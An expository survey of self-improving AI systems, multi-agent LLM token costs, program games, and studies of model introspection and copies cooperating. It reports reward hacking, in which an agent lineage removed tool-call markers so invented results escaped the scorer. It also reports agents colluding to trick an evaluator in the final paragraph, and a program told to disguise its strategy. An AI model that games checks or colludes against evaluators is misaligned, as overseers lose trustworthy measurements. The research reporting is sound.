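Moser and colleagues show that several changes to the gate don't help. A gate that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time can't exist either, because a program could turn it into a gate that needs no coins by following every possible sequence of tosses and taking the majority answer. No procedure can reliably find even one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a successor that the gate misjudges, but such a successor would still exist.

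If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine never makes a harmful rewrite, but it misses every improvement that it can't prove. This guarantee covers all the situations that the axioms describe, including untested ones. A machine that rejected every rewrite would be equally safe, so the guarantee is valuable only if the Gödel machine finds some proofs.

Tests accept many more successors, but they can pass bad ones and reject good ones. An agent that solves half of all tasks will often score 6 or 7 percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60 by chance. Limiting the running time and the number of candidates restores a weaker guarantee, that the gate can always identify which candidates improve the measured score. Running each of 80 candidates for at most a million steps, for example, takes about 80 million steps. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors in which the measured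 score rises with every rewrite while true performance falls. Each rewrite might, for example, fix one task in the test and break ten others outside it.

Zhang and colleagues saw a test fail in this way. The model in their agents sometimes invented results instead of using a tool, so they ran the Darwin machine with a score for avoiding this. The scoring code detected invented results by looking for markers that the agent's software recorded whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because its lineage had removed the markers. The invented results continued, but the scoring code could no longer detect them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and report that such cheating was more common when they didn't. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a 2026 system that likewise keeps a rewrite only after a hidden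 evaluation.

A proof could have ruled out this change, since "every tool call records a marker" is a property of ordinary code and doesn't depend on the model's weights. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that self-modifying programs be required to supply a proof with each modification, and argues that progress in language models and software verification makes this worth reconsidering. Checking a supplied proof requires no search. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle if the checker stays in place, because the checker can check each proof without assuming in advance that the successor will find good ones.

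## Copies of language models and what modelling each other costs

Many AI systems run dozens or hundreds of instances of one language model at once. These instances are near-copies because they have the same weights but different contexts. An instance's context is the text it has received and produced so far. One instance may be reading a contract while another repairs a program.

If instance A has the full context of a near-copy B, A can predict B by running the model they share on that context. This takes about as many tokens as B itself uses. Aaronson's Alice needed slightly more computing power than Bob, but A needs only the same model, as long as the prediction doesn't have to be ready before B acts.

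Language models normally pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so one run is one sample of what B might do. If B cooperates 90% of the time, A would need about 100 runs to estimate that probability to within about 3 percentage points. A may also lack part of B's context, such as a private message. And if B's instructions are to predict A before acting, A's run of B includes a run of A, which includes another run of B, and so on. A token limit will stop this regress, but perhaps before it produces an answer.

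### The token arithmetic

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which the examples below use.

Suppose 100 agents work on one project and each has a transcript of 10,000 tokens. If every agent reads the other 99 transcripts, each reads 990,000 tokens and the group reads 99 million, which costs $792. If one agent instead reads all 100 transcripts and writes a 2,000-token summary for everyone, it reads 1 million tokens and the 100 agents read another 200,000 between them. The total cost is less than $10.

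With n agents, transcripts of L tokens and a summary of s tokens, the first method takes n(n − 1)L tokens of reading and the second takes n(L + s). The first grows with the square of the number of agents:

| Agents | Everyone reads every other transcript | Everyone reads one summary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900,000 tokens, $7 | 120,000 tokens, $1 |
| 100 | 99 million tokens, $792 | 1.2 million tokens, $10 |
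| 1,000 | 9.99 billion tokens, $79,920 | 12 million tokens, $96 |

The summary takes little compute because it leaves out almost everything. For 100 agents, it has 20 tokens per agent, which is enough to record who is working on what but not to predict how a particular agent would respond to an unexpected message.

Caching, a form of memoisation, can reduce the computation needed to share full transcripts. As a language model processes a text, it can store intermediate results for each token, so it doesn't have to process the same text again when more follows. Copies can share these results because they have the same weights. If all 100 agents start their contexts with the same million tokens of transcripts, in the same order, the computer can process that text once instead of 100 times.

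The results for each token depend on everything before it, so the shared text has to come first. If each agent's context begins with its own instructions, the copies can't share the results for anything that follows. Stored results also take up memory, and the model has to read them for every new token it writes.

Caching also reduces the computation a single agent needs to keep up with the others. Suppose each of the 99 other transcripts grows by 1,000 tokens at a time, ten times. If the agent reprocesses every transcript in full after each addition, it processes 99 × (1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 10,000) tokens, or about 5.4 million. If it instead adds the new text to the end of its context and reuses the cache for everything earlier, it processes 990,000.

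Nested prediction increases the cost much faster than reading does. Suppose each of 100 agents predicts the other 99 by running them, and each run produces 10,000 tokens. With one level of prediction, an agent starts 99 runs and pays for 990,000 output tokens. With two levels, each simulated agent also runs 99 others, so one real agent causes 99 + 99² = 9,900 runs, or 99 million tokens. For all 100 agents, the total is 9.9 billion output tokens, which cost $396,000.

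Most of these runs are duplicates. There are only 100 different agents at each of the two simulated levels, so 200 stored runs could be enough for all the agents. These would cost $80, plus the cost of reading them. Every agent would have to accept the same stored sample of what another agent might do, and someone would need to have all 100 contexts, including any private parts.

### Programs that language models write for each other

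Language models can also write the programs for a program game, which moves some of the modelling into ordinary code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what such programs do. They used 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging 76 lines. A model had to read each strategy and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

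The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still got 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it wasn't just recognising a familiar name like tit for tat. Writing out the reasoning first used extra tokens but helped weaker models most, raising Mistral Small from 40.2% to 79.7%. For programs this short, running the code for ten rounds would take less compute and be more accurate. Reading the code is more useful when running the opponent could start a regress.

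In the main experiment, two agents that both used the model Kimi-K2 played each other through programs. Each match had ten stages:

1. Each agent saw the program its opponent had used in the previous stage, along with the results so far.
2. It described a strategy in words and then turned that strategy into a Python program.
3. The two programs played ten rounds. Each received the other's current source code as input and could analyse it before choosing a move.

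The agents had one of three objectives: to maximise their own score, to maximise it while cooperating as much as possible, or to maximise it using deception where that helped. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, they played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2.

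The researchers traced whether the opponent's source code influenced each program's decisions. Programs that used the code this way were most common in the first stage and then became much rarer. But the agents still modelled each other, and from the second stage on, another language model acting as judge classified only 9.9% of the programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The agents' language models now analysed the opponent's program between stages and wrote programs that mostly reacted to the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat.

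One program did simulate its opponent. In the Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing the nearest suitable coin. The agent's next program used that rule to calculate the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the move with the best resulting score. The plan included instructions to disguise this calculation as a simple rule. The simulation caused no regress because the program contained its own copy of the opponent's old rule and never ran the opponent's current code. If the opponent had changed its rule, the prediction would have been wrong.

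In a separate experiment, the researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two players wrote their programs independently, so two CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected. DeepSeek-V3's programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over ten games of 20 rounds, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. But the instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and using a strategy like tit for tat when the code comparison was inconclusive, so two programs could cooperate almost all the time without detecting any similarity.

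Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate which objectives would spread in a population where higher-scoring agents become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

### Strategies written in ordinary language

A language model can read a strategy that isn't a program. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine strategies, each a document of at most 1,000 tokens. In each round, one player could share a sum of money equally or take all of it. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and determined what the deciding player's strategy implied.

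One strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent, just as mutual cooperation and mutual defection were for A and B. The language model gave the answer that Mirror shares, without simulating a chain of decisions or proving anything, and two other models given the same pairs gave the same answer. Mirror finished first in the tournament, and a strategy that always takes finished last.

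Nine strategies give 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy against itself. The judge reads at most 2,000 tokens of strategy text per pair, or 162,000 in total, which costs about $1.30. This cost doesn't depend on how deeply the strategies refer to each other.

Glass attributes the cooperative result to the judge, not the strategies. A judge with a different tendency could have chosen the outcome where both players take, so the method lacks the kind of guarantee that Löb's theorem gives bounded FairBot. If each player used its own judge and the two judges chose differently, one player would share while the other took everything. Copies of one model are less likely to have this problem because they tend to read the same text the same way, much like agents that consult the same reflective oracle.

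Two of the other strategies avoid the ambiguity because their rules don't refer to the strategies themselves. One rule depends on whether a population of copies of the other player would cooperate among themselves, and the second depends on how the other player would treat someone who always shares. Using a language model as judge leads to occasional misreadings. The two additional judges agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and all the disagreements were about borderline cases.

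### How well models predict themselves

If an instance could predict its own behaviour without running itself, it could also predict its copies with little computation. In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted these properties better than a different model trained on the same information about it. This suggested that a model has access to facts about itself that others can't learn from its behaviour.

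Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the result is consistent with self-simulation. For example, a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give could work out the answer internally and then read off the letter. This would save the tokens needed to write the answer but still require much of the same computation. It may work for a short answer, but an agent that usually reasons for 10,000 tokens before acting can't be expected to fit all that reasoning into the few steps before a one-word prediction.

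Later work also questioned whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted other models better the more similar the two were, but had no additional advantage when predicting themselves. The explanation matters less for predicting copies, because an instance with the same weights is as similar as another agent can be.

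Song and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could obtain with the same computation or less. In one experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The same model and several others then make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. If they do equally well, the original report contains nothing that an outsider couldn't have inferred. Singh and colleagues say that some apparent successes fail this test.

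Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models seemed to predict features of their own internal states. A simple classifier given only the input words did as well as the model. They also re-examined experiments in which a model detects that researchers have altered its internal state. Four open-weight models often reported tampering when the researchers had only written a strange prompt. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to tell what.

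The most carefully controlled positive result they describe comes from Plunkett and colleagues in 2025, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people with different preferences. A person choosing a flat, for example, might care a lot about one feature and little about another. The training data contained the choices but not the strength of the preferences. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, their answers correlated with the weights that governed their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training in accurate self-report raised these correlations to about 0.75.

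Such a report could save computation, because each person's preferences consist of five numbers, and someone who knows them can predict thousands of choices without running the model. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variation. An observer could also estimate the same numbers by watching enough choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, says the evidence is mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states. Running the other instance's prompt is still more dependable for anyone who has that prompt.

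### What happens when models play against copies

A model also has to recognise that a copy's choice is linked to its own. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether being told about a copy changes how models play. Two players receive 10 points each in every one of 20 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally.

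Each contributed point returns 0.8 to each player. A player who contributes one more point alone loses 0.2, but if both do, each gains 0.6. An agent certain that it faced an identical copy would therefore contribute all 10 points, and both would end the round with 16 points instead of 10.

In the first two studies, the researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. The second statement was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The researchers also told each model to prioritise the common good, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction.

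Telling the models that they were playing themselves changed their contributions by up to about 4 points, but did not consistently increase them. In the first study, when both players had selfish instructions, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 each contributed about 3 points more if told this. When both had instructions to promote the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less. In the second study, the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating who the opponent was. The change for two players with selfish instructions fell to 0.1 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Sonnet 4.

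In the third study, four real instances of the same model played together, all with the same instructions. Sonnet 4 with instructions to promote the common good contributed up to 2.5 points more when told the others were copies, and so did Qwen3 with selfish instructions. Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less. For GPT-4o the difference wasn't statistically significant.

An agent choosing one policy for all its copies would have contributed more under every set of instructions, which these models did not do. The models seldom mentioned in their reasoning that they were playing themselves. When they did, they sometimes observed that both players had similar reasoning abilities, which could be as much a reason to expect defection as cooperation. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

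*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses a game in which a guess can show how many steps of reasoning a player took. Players guess a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. One version of the prompt describes the opponents as "AI models like you". A player who expects an average of 50 guesses 33, one who expects others to reason this way guesses 22, and after ten such steps the guess is below 1. A player who expects copies to guess the same number can skip these steps, because 0 is the only number equal to two-thirds of itself. But a guess of 0 doesn't prove that a model reasoned about its copies, since the game is a standard textbook example.

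### Measured costs of teams

Anthropic reported in June 2025 that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Not all of that increase is due to coordination, because a single agent also uses more tokens than a chat.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents and teams more directly by giving both the same amount of computation. They tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, to 70.0% worse on a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse on that planning task.

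When agents have a fixed token budget, sending messages leaves fewer tokens for the work. Kim and colleagues found that using a team usually stopped improving results once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. By their measure, agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work first. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best kind of organisation in 87% of new cases.

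*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changes as a team of agents grows. In its software development tasks, tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight agents and then rose, while total token use kept growing.

A calculation shows how such a minimum can arise. Suppose a job takes 640,000 tokens of work, divided equally, and each agent also spends 10,000 tokens keeping up with each of the others. Four agents use 190,000 tokens each, eight use 150,000, and sixteen use 190,000 again. Adding agents makes the job finish sooner, up to eight, but it always increases the total used by all the agents together, from 640,000 tokens with one agent to 1.2 million with eight.

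Sharing discoveries can reverse this if the problem is hard enough. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange files through a shared directory, with no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of k communicating agents solved as many tasks as 4k agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. In a contest to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits, four communicating agents reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution. But separate agents sometimes did better when computation was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

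*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the largest team in these reports, 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The new team used about 2 billion output tokens, or 2 million per agent, which would cost about $80,000 at Fable 5.2's list price. Some of the saving may come from the newer model and from the 47 lemmas that the team received from the earlier proof.

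If each of the 1,000 agents had read everything the others wrote, they would have read about 2 trillion tokens, at a cost of around $16 million. Instead, one lead agent divided up the work, and the 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished results. The first attempts in the earlier project had failed because agents lost track of what the others had done, so some shared record was clearly needed.

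The agents also did not need to model each other closely in this task, because the proof checker Lean verified every piece. An agent could use another agent's lemma without knowing how the other agent had reasoned.

### Which theoretical methods these systems resemble

Most working teams avoid the regress by modelling in only one direction. The lead agent considers what the helpers can do, and the helpers mostly follow instructions without predicting the lead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with clear requests and responses. They have more trouble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. Only the peer arrangement requires each agent to consider what the other expects of it.

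Copies with the same weights also share a policy in effect, so in similar contexts they tend to choose the same action even when they should divide the work. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 instances of GPT-6.1 Sol that were told to build a thriving civilisation in the video game Minecraft. They cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds and later had to ration food in crowded shelters.

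The 50 agents used a directory of their names to act differently from one another. The agent listed first became the leader, and others asked it for approval. The directory gave each copy a distinct input that all of them could see, much like the messages "you are player 1" and "you are player 2". The agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours. One message from every agent to every other would take 2,450, so they can't have talked much with most of the others.

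Three other methods from the theory don't appear in any of these teams: stopping chains of simulation with a grounding probability, giving members a shared random sequence, and having agents search for proofs about each other's decisions. Lean checks the agents' mathematics but proves nothing about how they will behave. Limits on tokens and time end every run, but they work like BudgetBot's time limit and don't ensure that agents have reached consistent predictions by then.

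Copies can nevertheless cooperate in ways that resemble program equilibria. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated incidents in 2026 in which agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which seems irrational for an agent that cares only about its own result. The agents may have treated their choices as linked, as identical copies can. Or they may have shared a goal, in which case giving up one run to help the rest was best for all of them and there was no dilemma. Experiments that give copies conflicting goals, such as Long and Teplica's, can help distinguish these explanations.
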